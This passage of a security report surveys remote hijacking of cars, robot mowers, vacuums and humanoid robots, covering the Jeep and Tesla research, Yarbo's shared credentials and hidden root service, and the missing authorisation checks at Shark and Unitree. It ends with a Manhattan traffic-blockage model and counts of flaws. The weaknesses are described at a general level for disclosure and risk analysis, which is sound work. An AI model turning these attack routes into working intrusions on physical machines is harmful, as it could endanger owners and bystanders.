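The early researchers could brake a car but not steer it. Checkoway and colleagues noted in 2011 that steering and the parking brake were the last major functions outside computer control in most cars. In a car without driver assistance, the power-steering motor adds to the force of the driver's hands. The steering unit does not need to accept requests from anywhere else, so an attacker on the CAN bus has no steering request to forge.

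Automatic parking gave attackers a way to steer a car. The parking unit works out a path into the space and sends the steering unit a series of messages that specify how hard to turn the wheel. The steering unit must accept these messages for the feature to work, and on a classic CAN bus a forged message looks like a real one. Valasek and Miller could steer the Ford and the Toyota because carmakers had added parking and lane-keeping features since the 2010 experiments.

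Their Jeep had four useful features of this kind. Adaptive cruise control could slow it to a stop. Collision prevention could brake without the driver, lane-keeping could adjust the steering on a motorway, and parking assistance could turn the wheel much further at low speed. Valasek and Miller thought these features made drivers safer overall. They probably do, since crashes are common and no one had reported a criminal attack of this type.

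The computers in a self-driving car must be able to steer, brake, accelerate and change gear at every speed the car is allowed to reach. A steering unit that accepts large movements only while parking works in a Jeep with a driver, but a robotaxi with one couldn't turn at a junction. Designers therefore have to remove some of the restrictions that hindered Miller and Valasek and replace them with other limits.

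A driverless car may also have nobody on board who can counter a hacked steering command. A driver who feels the wheel move can grip it and brake, but a passenger in the back can't, and might not have time to anyway. At 50 km/h, a moderate swerve with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared moves a car 1.5 metres in the first second, enough to put part of it in the next lane.

### Tesla's gateway and its Autopilot computer

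In 2016, Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked Tesla's Model S by a route much like the one used on the Jeep. The researchers took over the computer behind the dashboard screen, but a gateway kept it from sending CAN messages directly. According to Miller, the gateway also accepted new software without verifying it, and Tesla added a signature check after the attack.

The team's second attack, in 2017, tested Tesla's repairs. Nie, Liu and colleagues write in *Over-the-Air* that the work had become much more difficult. Tesla had fixed almost all the publicly known flaws in the core of the screen computer's operating system, so the team had to find a new flaw to gain root access, or full control over the computer's software. The browser was an easier target because Tesla had long kept an old version.

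The gateway now checked signatures, and the researchers concluded that they could not break the cryptography. But a flaw in how the gateway handled files let them install a program that had not been checked. They could then run their own code on the gateway and reprogram other control units, as they had the year before. They demonstrated this by making a Model X play their own version of its "Holiday Show", a hidden entertainment feature.

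This qualifies Miller's lesson about signed software. The signature check made more work for a skilled team and would have deterred many others, but its protection of the gateway depended on the security of the ordinary code around it.

Nie and colleagues also gained root access to the Autopilot computer of a Model X, which runs Tesla's driver assistance. They believed they were the first to demonstrate this on such a module. Its update program accepted certain commands from the screen computer without authentication, and the team used them to take over the Autopilot computer. They tested the gateway and the Autopilot computer on different software versions.

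The paper does not show the researchers steering or braking through the Autopilot computer. Someone with root access to that computer could presumably send the same steering and braking requests that Autopilot sends, and the control units would probably accept them. As with Summon, an attacker might then move the car without breaking into Tesla's core layer of driving controls.

Updates are one reason a maker can't just cut the link between the screen computer and the driving controls. Nie and colleagues found that a message from Tesla's server starts an update. The screen computer then downloads a bundle of files, verifies it, and distributes the files to the car's other units. An intruder in the backend could start this process, but would still need correctly signed software. Tesla fixed the browser flaw quickly after the team reported it, and replaced the browser's old software in early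 2018.

### What newer cars add, and what tests still find

Carmakers now commonly run the screen and the driving functions on different operating systems. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* lists the systems in dozens of models from 2014 to 2026. A 2023 Polestar, for example, uses Google's Android Automotive for the screen, and Nvidia's Drive OS and BlackBerry's QNX for safety and driver assistance. Because the systems are separate, an intruder who exploits a flaw in the screen's software doesn't automatically gain control of the driving software.

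Carmakers, however, are replacing many small control units with a few powerful computers, which may run several operating systems side by side. A program called a hypervisor keeps these systems apart and, if it works, replaces physical separation at lower cost. The paper describes a flaw that lets an intruder move from one system to another as one of the main threats to such cars.

Certificates give only partial reassurance about this separation. QNX and the newer version of Drive OS hold the highest grade for functional safety, which mostly concerns dangerous malfunctions. On a separate cybersecurity scale from 1 to 4, the paper gives both systems a 2. Several other systems with the top safety grade have no cybersecurity grade. Automotive Grade Linux, which many makers use for their screens, has no recognised automotive certificate for either safety or cybersecurity.

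The researchers also tested how far publicly known flaws in ordinary computer systems carry over to vehicle software. They found a wide range of possible threats but ran into practical obstacles when they tried to exploit them. Because they worked in a software environment on ordinary computers, their results provide little evidence about whether an intruder could get through the gateway of a finished car. A list of known flaws is also an unreliable guide to which ones remain open, because scanning tools cannot always detect which repairs a system has received. Few tests follow an attack through every layer of a modern car.

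Outsiders also can't easily find out which cars have which protections. Miller asked in 2019 how many carmakers had put a gateway between the screen and the steering, how many required signed software on their control units, and how many watched the CAN bus for unusual messages. Carmakers had not published these figures, and he doubted they shared them with one another.

In 2025, Kaspersky reported a gap that at least one carmaker seems to have left. Kaspersky's staff reprogrammed a modem from the carmaker's own servers, and the modem accepted altered software, as the Jeep's gateway chip had done ten years earlier.

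## Demonstrations on robot mowers, vacuum cleaners and walking robots

In spring 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, drove a robot mower onto a man lying on the ground in California. The mower, made by Yarbo, a company in Shenzhen, China, weighed about 200 pounds (90 kg). Yarbo's mowers accept driving commands, and the company's servers relayed such commands from unauthorized people. Makris therefore did not have to forge messages on an internal network, as the teams that hacked the Jeep and the Teslas did.

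Researchers reported similar flaws that year in Mammotion mowers, Shark and DJI vacuum cleaners, and a Unitree humanoid robot. The evidence that an intruder could move the machine, not just look through its camera, is much stronger for some of these products than for others.

### The Yarbo mower

The man on the ground was Hollister, an editor at the technology site The Verge, who describes the test in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026). He ran it with the permission of the mower's owner, Matt Petach. The blades were off, and Makris drove the mower in reverse so that its tank treads would reach Hollister first. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him down with about half its weight before Makris moved it away. Makris also took control of the same mower during a mowing job.

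During an earlier video call, Makris interrupted a Yarbo mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick while watching through its camera. The article mentions no permission from the owner. By contrast, the researchers who took over cars through the manufacturers' servers used their own cars or asked the owners first.

Makris could see data from more than 11,000 Yarbo robots worldwide, but Hollister watched him drive only two. Hollister confirmed that the data was real by using it to find two owners at home in California and showing each owner his own Wi-Fi password.

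Two separate weaknesses gave an outsider this much power. One was in the message server, which relays short messages between robots, phones and Yarbo. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), advisory ICSA-26-162-01 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the phone app contained one set of login details shared by every user and robot. Anyone who extracted them could read status data from the whole fleet. They could also send orders to any robot if they knew its serial number, which the status data revealed. CISA rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

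The server also never checked which robots a user was allowed to command, a related flaw that CISA rated 8.1. Removing the shared login would not have been enough, because an attacker with one customer's stolen login could still have commanded the whole fleet. CISA credits both findings to Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec, so Makris is not the only source for the flaws in Yarbo's message server.

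The other weakness was a hidden remote-access service on every robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, a disclosure record from the hackers' group through which Makris published, describes a service that gives root access over the internet and remains after a factory reset or ordinary updates. The service requires a password, but Yarbo had given all its robots the same one. According to Hollister, owners could not fix this by changing the password, because each update from Yarbo changed it back.

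An intruder who gets in through the message server can use only the robot's command set, which for a Yarbo includes driving. Root access removes that limit. Hollister describes the robot as a full Linux computer, and nothing in his account suggests that a gateway separates that computer from the motors.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, covers a third problem, easily confused with the one in the backend. Each robot ran a small message server that accepted commands from any device on the same local network without a login. A visitor on the owner's Wi-Fi could have exploited this flaw, but an attacker elsewhere would first have needed access to that network.

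Makris had credentials that worked for Yarbo's whole fleet, so he did not need to take over the company's servers. The danger to a person lying under a mower is much the same either way. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the mowers as AI systems because they navigate gardens on their own. Their navigation gave no protection, since Makris took over the driving.

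### The emergency stop and the blades

Makris told Hollister that after someone presses the mower's large red emergency stop button, a hacker can send a command that unlocks the machine again. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) and TechSpot both repeat Makris's claim, but Hollister does not describe trying the command. Yarbo has not publicly disputed the claim.

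If Makris is right, the button depends on software that also accepts remote commands. A button wired to cut the motors' power would not have this weakness. The difference matters most just after an accident, when someone who has pressed the button and is kneeling to free a trapped foot will assume that the machine can't start again.

Nobody has publicly shown a remote attacker starting the blades. Hollister writes that an intruder could reprogram the robot to do so, which is plausible given root access. An attacker might not need to start them. The New York mower was already cutting when Makris took control, so its blades were presumably turning just before. The article does not say whether they stopped when he began to steer.

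### Yarbo's replies and repairs

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026, according to AHA!'s timeline. He found no security contact and ended up with customer support. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, Yarbo defended remote access as a deliberate choice that let it "provide timely and accurate solutions to mechanical or software concerns". Yarbo also assured him that "your Yarbo remains completely secure and under your exclusive control".

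Makris published his findings on 7 May, 25 days after his first message, without waiting for repairs. Security researchers usually wait, because criminals also read such reports. Makris told Hollister that he doubted Yarbo would fix anything unless somebody shamed it publicly, and the next day's events give his view some support. In a statement dated 8 May, Yarbo (2026) called his core technical findings accurate, admitted that its first response had not reflected their seriousness, and apologised. By then it had switched off the remote-access connections and reset the root passwords.

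Yarbo still wanted to keep remote access for its own authorised staff, but gave up that position within days. Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, reports a call on 11 May in which co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann promised that remote access would exist only on robots whose owners asked for it. Kohlmann also said that every robot would soon have its own root password, and that the first 1,000 machines had received the new software. Yarbo will not give owners these passwords, which is sensible but makes the promise hard for outsiders to check. Hollister suggests that Makris might be able to check it.

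Yarbo announced in its first progress report that the old root passwords and remote-access credentials no longer worked, but that separate credentials for each robot were still to come. In its next report, on the second phase, Yarbo said that users and devices could now command only machines they owned or had permission to use. CISA published its advisory on 11 June, reporting no known malicious use of the flaws and telling owners to install version 3.17.4 or later of the app. Yarbo's second-phase report lists a newer app version, 3.18.6, and version 3.13.11 of the robot's own software, so an owner who installed only the minimum in the advisory would have missed part of the repair.

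These changes should stop what Makris did. They would probably do much less against an intruder who controlled Yarbo's servers, because the servers control who may command which robot, and the intruder could change those permissions. In its three statements, Yarbo also does not mention the emergency stop or say that the robots themselves now reject any dangerous commands.

### Mammotion's mowers

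In September 2026 researchers reported 14 flaws in the online services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Olivier (2026) writes in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* that some of the flaws exposed personal data and others let an attacker control a mower remotely. An attacker could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts.

The number of mowers at risk is uncertain, because one account holder may own two machines and another may have sold theirs. It is also unclear how much control an attacker could gain. Olivier begins with the idea of a mower that changes owners without leaving the garden, which suggests that an attacker could do whatever the owner can do through the app. That would normally include starting a mowing job, during which the blades turn. Steering the mower towards a particular person would require more control than that. The evidence for physical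 danger is therefore weaker than for Yarbo, although many more customers were involved. The French headline describes the danger in the past tense, which may mean the flaw was fixed but doesn't confirm it.

### Two makes of vacuum cleaner

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum he had bought and extracted its certificate, the digital ID it uses to log in to the maker's cloud service at Amazon. According to CyberInsider (2026), he then used the certificate to run his own commands on a second Shark vacuum he owned, and showed that he could control its movement remotely. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, describes this as root access to other people's machines. The access also exposed stored maps of the home, Wi-Fi passwords and, on models with a camera, live video.

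The researcher watched traffic in one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted about 1.5 million Shark devices. At least 673,816 of them gave a reply that he associated with the vulnerable feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) points out that he observed these machines without testing them individually. His figure is a reasonable estimate of how many vacuums had the feature, but he demonstrated the takeover on only one. CyberInsider adds that another Shark vacuum he examined, which ran older software, had stricter permissions. The company may therefore have introduced the fault when it changed how it set up new machines.

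SharkNinja, the maker, received the report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) dates the fix to 20 July. SharkNinja made the change in its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install, and says it has "completely addressed" the problem.

DJI's Romo vacuum is a less certain case. Sammy Azdoufal wrote an app to drive his new Romo with a PlayStation controller, using an AI coding assistant to help work out how the vacuum communicated. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer security team, reports that when the app connected to DJI's servers, they accepted his login for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He found this flaw by accident, which is a more immediate concern than the possibility, raised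 by Fortune (2026), that AI agents could take over a whole neighbourhood's devices.

Accounts differ on what Azdoufal could make the other vacuums do. Hollister writes that thousands began following his commands. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) describes access to live cameras, microphones and home maps. Azdoufal had built his app to drive a vacuum, so it probably could have driven a stranger's, but this is weaker evidence than a report of him doing so. TechSpot also gives a higher total of over 10,000 devices, which may include other DJI products. DJI had sent out automatic patches by 18 February 2026.

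### Unitree's humanoid

An attacker must be much closer to the robot in the humanoid case. On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the movements of the Unitree G1 EDU. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one starts from a neighbouring position on the network and the other over Bluetooth, which has a short range.

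The Bluetooth attack also depended on Unitree's cloud service. The robot accepted an opening message from any nearby device without pairing, but the attacker needed a secret key to go further. The cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. The key let the attacker reach the robot's Wi-Fi setup program, and a memory error in that program gave the attacker root access.

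Someone with that access could presumably make the robot walk, swing an arm or fall over, although The Hacker News describes control of the computer, not specific movements. Laflamme believes that a hacked robot could pass the attack on to another within range. He tested this on two robots in one room, which shows that the attack can pass between robots but gives little evidence of how quickly it would spread among robots in separate buildings.

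Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. This stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but an attacker who already had a robot's key could still carry out the remaining steps. Laflamme says new robot software, released on 1 September, blocks those steps, but he had not tested it himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

Earlier flaws exposed Unitree robots to attacks both from nearby and from a distance. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a Bluetooth attack on the G1 that needed no server, because the credentials were the same on every robot. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the same flaw in another humanoid and two robot dogs. Makris and his colleague Kevin Finisterre found an undisclosed connection in an older robot dog, the Go1, that allowed remote access from anywhere. It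 was much like the one Makris later found in Yarbo's mowers. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that strangers could watch a Go1's cameras without logging in, and could fully control the dog if its owner had not changed the default password. Unitree cancelled the key behind that connection two days after the report, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894*.

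Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, can steer it without logging in. This attack also requires being near the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. listed no fix as of 4 December 2026.

### A genuine login for the wrong machine

In most of these cases, the company's server confirmed that a device or customer was genuine but did not check which machines that device or customer was allowed to command. Security engineers call the first check authentication and the second authorisation. A hotel would have the same fault if each guest's key card opened every room. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth, who called the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

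Shared passwords are a different mistake. If every robot logs in with the same details, the server can't distinguish between them, so it can't restrict which ones a caller may command. Separate credentials make that restriction possible, but the server still has to enforce it. Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, yet tokay0 could use one vacuum's certificate to command another. Yarbo's second phase of repairs, which limited each user to their own machines, therefore mattered more than the new passwords.

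The mistake also occurs without a backend. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025) records that mowers and vacuums from Ecovacs, whose vacuums real intruders have hijacked in people's homes, shared one fixed key for Bluetooth messages, so a person standing nearby could control any of them.

A company can quickly repair a missing permission check on a server once it decides to act, as SharkNinja and Unitree did. Yarbo's repair took longer, partly because the shared credentials were also in the robots and the app. SharkNinja's delay of about four months seems to have had little to do with engineering, since the fix came a week after publication.

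### Whether obstacle detection stayed on

Hollister lay down partly to find out whether the mower had any working obstacle avoidance. It climbed onto him, but it was reversing and may have had no sensors that could detect a person behind it. Or it may ignore obstacles whenever someone steers it by joystick, which would be useful for freeing a mower stuck against a bush. Driving the same mower forwards at a dummy, once during a mowing job and once by joystick, would help to distinguish these explanations, but Hollister reports no such test.

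CyberInsider reported that the researcher controlled the Shark vacuum's movement, but did not say whether the vacuum still stopped or turned when it met an obstacle. Hughes's Tesla demonstration did not answer this question either.

Active obstacle detection could prevent most injuries if an intruder can only send commands that the robot normally accepts. It offers less protection against an intruder with root access, who can alter or stop programs on the robot's computer. *Cybersecurity AI* lists obstacle avoidance among the G1's internal components, alongside path planning and speech recognition. If it runs as an ordinary program on a computer the intruder controls, the intruder can probably switch it off. A bump sensor wired directly to the motor circuit would keep working.

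### How these machines compare with cars

A 90 kg mower moving at 1 metre per second has 45 joules of kinetic energy, a tiny fraction of what a car has at 50 km/h. Its impact would hardly hurt a standing adult, who could also step aside. The danger comes from its blades and from its weight on someone lying down. A small child or a person asleep on the grass might not get away in time, and the mower's camera lets a distant attacker wait for such a person to appear. The danger from walking robots is between that of mowers and cars, because they can move faster than a mower and can topple onto people. A vacuum weighs only a few kilograms and has no exposed blades, so the worst likely injury is from tripping over it, and the live camera is a more serious problem for most owners.

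Cars are far more dangerous than these robots when they move, but an attacker also faces more barriers to moving them. Kia's and Subaru's servers had no command to drive, and going further would have required getting through the gateway. Yarbo's command set already included driving. Root access to a Shark vacuum let tokay0 move it, and the attacks on the G1 reached the computer that controls its legs. Someone who controls a robot company's servers may therefore need much less skill to cause motion than someone who has broken into a carmaker's, though robots usually move with less energy.

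Official inspection also differs between cars and robots. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must show an approval authority that its cars and servers are adequately defended against hacking before it can sell a new type of car. Malwarebytes notes that the US law on the security of connected devices is meant for equipment used by the federal government and does not directly apply to Yarbo. Yarbo had sold thousands of machines with the same root password before an independent researcher examined the software.

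## Incidents in use, counts of flaws and estimates of scale

As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have injured anyone by breaking into the server behind a self-driving car, mower or robot. Intruders have used company servers to disable ordinary cars and to frighten people with their own vacuum cleaners. Companies have also disabled their own vehicles by accident, which gives some idea of what an intruder with the same access could do.

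The lack of known injuries is only mildly reassuring, because investigators could mistake an attack of this kind for a malfunction. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek hacked never alerted its maker. If a driverless car braked hard for no visible reason, investigators would probably suspect a fault in its software or sensors first, and would need the company's server logs to discover an attack.

### Two deliberate attacks

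In February 2010 more than 100 people in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns kept sounding. They had all bought from the same dealership, which fitted cars with a small box that let staff block the ignition or sound the horn through the box supplier's website when a buyer missed payments. Police arrested a man whom the dealership had recently laid off. The dealership had closed his account, but *Wired* reported at the time that he had allegedly used a colleague's. He first searched for particular customers by name, then worked alphabetically through a list of about 1,100 cars. The trouble stopped after five days, when the dealership reset its staff's passwords.

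This is the clearest known case of a malicious attack on many cars through a backend, and it required no software flaw. It also supports Curry's worry about how much access carmakers give their employees. Customers missed work and called tow trucks, but nobody lost power on a motorway, because the box could not stop a running engine. If it had been able to, the same borrowed login could have caused crashes.

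In 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US homes. They shouted racist abuse through one in Minnesota in front of its owner's family, and used another in Los Angeles to chase its owner's dog, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords, which attackers steal from one service and try on others. The video feature also required a PIN, but only the phone app checked it, so an intruder could bypass it.

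The same year, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke hijacked Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth, a demonstration that *Cybersecurity AI* cites. Their method works only from nearby. If the company's explanation of the real attacks is right, those intruders logged in as the customer and the company's servers passed on their commands, so they could have been anywhere and didn't need to control the servers. The harm was limited mostly because the robots were small. A stranger with a Yarbo owner's login would have controlled a 90 kg mower.

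### A bad update, a power cut and a prank

In October 2025 an over-the-air update caused some Jeep 4xe plug-in hybrids to lose drive power while people were driving them. Some owners reported that this happened at motorway speed. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew the update and sent out a repair.

In this case, an update from the maker's own servers cut drive power in moving cars. It was not an attack, but it shows that such an update can do this, which the researchers' demonstrations had left open. The update was genuine, so a signature check would have let it through. An intruder who could get an update signed could do the same on purpose, and to more cars, unless the maker releases its updates in stages.

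That December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, and Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out for staff to confirm that they could cross. Waymo suspended its service, and later said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more readily. An attacker who shut down the assistance service on the day of a power cut or an earthquake could strand many cars, but would probably strand fewer on a normal day, when fewer need help.

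News reports in 2026 also described mass stoppages of robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu. The cause is hard to identify from a stoppage alone, because a server fault, a lost connection and an overcautious learned controller can all look the same to a bystander.

People can stop robotaxis without breaking into any system. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) describes how Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to one dead-end street at the same moment. The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Authentication and authorisation would not have helped, because every order came from a customer entitled to place it. A limit on how many cars the server sends to one street would have helped, but it would not stop an intruder who controlled the server. Such an intruder could send more than 50 cars and choose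 a street outside a hospital.

In 2025, the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested what manufacturers could do remotely to its buses. It compared a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong with an older one from the Dutch maker VDL, at an underground site cut off from outside signals. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not have an equivalent weakness because it could not receive updates over the air.

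Ruter did not show Yutong stopping a bus in traffic and had no evidence that the company had ever tried. Public discussion of the test focused on Yutong's nationality, but Stellantis had similar access to its Jeeps. Anyone who breaks into a manufacturer's update system may gain that access, wherever the company is based.

### How a stopped car can hurt people

A stopped car is far more dangerous in the fast lane than in a car park. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. The driver may not see the stopped car from that far away if it is in fog or just over the crest of a hill. Losing drive power is less dangerous than sudden braking, because the car coasts and the person at the wheel can usually steer it to the side of the road. A robotaxi passenger depends on the car's software to steer it there.

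People who get out of a car in a live lane may be hit by other traffic. Blocked streets also delay ambulances and fire engines, and a delay of a few minutes can kill someone whose heart has stopped. These deaths would be hard to trace to an attack because they would look like the result of ordinary collisions or slow ambulances, and they might happen several streets away from the cars that caused them.

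### How many stopped cars would block Manhattan

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, estimated how many disabled cars it would take to break up a city's road network. They assumed that many cars stopped at the same moment, wherever they were, and that all other drivers went around them where there was room. They did not examine how hackers would get in.

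The researchers first simulated a three-lane road, using standard equations for how drivers follow one another and change lanes. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations and slowed sharply in the rest. The simulations ranged from almost empty roads to full ones, and from no cars disabled to all of them, so the 85% is not the chance that a real attack would block a road.

The more useful result was that blockages depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre of lane and hardly at all on the amount of other traffic. A road closes when disabled cars happen to form a barrier across every lane, with gaps too small for another car to get through. Physicists call this percolation. An ordinary traffic jam, by contrast, builds up gradually as cars arrive behind an obstacle.

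The team calculated the probability of a barrier directly from geometry. If two cars stop at random places in neighbouring lanes of a road of length *L*, a third car can pass between them only if their centres are at least a distance *s* apart. The researchers set *s* at 14 metres, twice the 7 metres that a car takes up in dense traffic. The probability that the two cars are less than *s* apart is (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*).

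A road with ℓ lanes needs one disabled car in each lane, and each must be too close to the car in the next lane, so the formula raises that probability to the power ℓ − 1. If each kilometre of lane holds ρ disabled cars, then each lane holds *L*ρ of them, and there are (*L*ρ)^ℓ ways to pick one car from each lane. The probability that at least one of these combinations blocks the road is

$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

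On a two-lane road 1 kilometre long with six disabled cars in each lane, any given pair of cars, one from each lane, has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road. There are 36 such pairs, so the chance that at least one blocks it is about 64%. Six cars per kilometre of lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. With a third lane and six more disabled cars, the probability of a blockage falls to about 15%, because three cars now have to line up. The formula closely matched the team's simulations. It also matched tests using US government recordings of real traffic, in which the team treated randomly chosen cars as disabled.

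Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They randomly marked each street as open or blocked, according to its own probability of being blocked, and checked which junctions a driver could still reach from which others.

| Disabled cars per km of lane | Effect on Manhattan in the model |
|---|---|
| About 5 | Disruptive traffic jams begin |
| Up to about 10 | Small areas lose their connection, but drivers can reach nearly every hospital and fire station |
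| About 13 | The street network breaks into separate pieces |
| More than about 20 | Almost every road is blocked |
| More than about 30 | Drivers can reach a hospital or fire station only from the junction where it stands |

The critical figure of 13 is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads, or 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. Smaller attacks could still cause serious local disruption. With 2,500 disabled cars spread across the island, more than 95% of street connections usually remained intact. In one random run, however, over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were blocked.

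Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If hackers disabled all the cars of one of these makers at rush hour, the model gives a probability of more than 40% that the city's road network would break up. If they disabled the cars of two, the probability is more than 95%.

These last figures are probably too high. The model assumes that every registered car from a maker is connected and vulnerable, but many older cars have no modem. It also assumes that disabled cars stay where they stopped, but people push dead cars aside and police tow them. Drivers in a hurry also mount the pavement to get past. A robotaxi that makes a proper safe stop would pull over first if it could.

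The formula overestimates the chance that a single-lane street is blocked. With one lane, it gives a probability of 100% as soon as there are any disabled cars in the city, even if none of them is on that street. At 13 disabled cars per kilometre, a 100-metre single-lane block would hold 1.3 of them on average, and if they were scattered at random, about a quarter of such blocks would have none. The real threshold may therefore be somewhat higher than 13. However, the map calculation leaves out the queues that form behind disabled cars, so it understates the disruption caused by smaller numbers of them.

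No event has tested the prediction. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at one time, far too few to produce the predicted effect. According to Hong, the city's mayor has refused to renew Waymo's licence, so an attack on Manhattan's traffic would for now have to use ordinary connected cars. No command in the owners' apps is known to stop such a car in traffic, so the more likely route is a faulty or malicious update like the one that disabled the Jeeps. Such an update would block traffic suddenly only if all the cars failed within a few minutes of one another.

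The 2019 paper proposes dividing the cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, a break-in at one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city into disconnected areas. The servers have to be divided too, because 20 mobile networks would offer little protection if all the cars took their updates from one backend.

### What a count of flaws measures

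The Manhattan model assumes a successful break-in. To judge how likely one is, researchers often start by counting reported flaws. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 flaws in car software, reported between January 2022 and September 2024. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that external applications had the largest share, at 36.2%, ahead of chips and embedded software at 23.5% and telematics at 14.8%.

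Basu says in gHale (2026), *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, that the share of flaws found in apps, websites and cloud services nearly tripled from the previous decade. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes this as a shift of flaws from the car's own computers to the services connected to it. Basu was surprised by how basic some of the flaws were, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation. Shah and Curry used such a password to break into two carmakers' login servers in 2026.

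A rise in the share of reported flaws that are in outside services is good evidence about where people now find flaws. It is much weaker evidence that the servers have become less secure, because the share can rise when the number of server flaws does not. Suppose that 12 of 100 reported flaws are in outside services. If researchers later report the same 12 but only 21 others, the share triples to 36% with no additional server flaws.

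The total also depends on which flaws researchers include. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), an earlier study from the same universities, found 1,663 flaws reported from 2018 to September 2024, or about 20 a month. The newer study found 413, or fewer than 13 a month, over a period that the earlier study also covers. The two studies presumably used different rules for which flaws count as car flaws.

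Severity ratings also do not show how many flaws would let an attacker control a vehicle. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% of the 413 flaws had a high rating, but the rating describes how bad the consequences of a flaw could be, and many of the worst consequences concern data. For example, in December 2024 it emerged that a Volkswagen cloud service had left the locations and owners' contact details of about 800,000 electric cars open on the internet for months. A stalker could have learned a great deal from those records but could not have used them to move a car. gHale reports that the company closed the leak before attackers used it.

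Researchers can't calculate a rate of attack from a list of flaws, because the list doesn't show how many attacks took place, on how many machines or over how long. One entry may describe a fault in every car a company has sold, and the next a fault in a rarely used component. Öz reports that only 17 flaws relevant to cars from the study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, although the catalogue can't include flaws exploited only in attacks that nobody noticed.

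The man in Austin had a colleague's password, Walz's friends in San Francisco had ordinary Waymo accounts, and the Jeep update was an accident. None of these incidents required the kind of flaw that the databases record, so a carmaker with no reported flaws could still suffer all three.

The best public count of robot flaws comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. On 2 December 2026 it launched an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, while only eight flaws required someone to touch the hardware.

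The 79.1% figure includes both attacks from another continent and Bluetooth attacks from nearby, so it can't be used to count the flaws an intruder could exploit through a company's server. A closer estimate is the 167 of 255 robot-specific flaws that could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. Some of those may still require access to the owner's Wi-Fi, as one of Yarbo's flaws did.

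The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own assessment, not a count of proven attacks. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 robot flaws (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. Companies may have fixed some of the others in their cloud services without telling anyone. Even so, the gap is consistent with researchers' experience with Yarbo and SharkNinja, which acted only after someone had published the flaws or was about to.

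### Whether AI has made flaws cheaper to find

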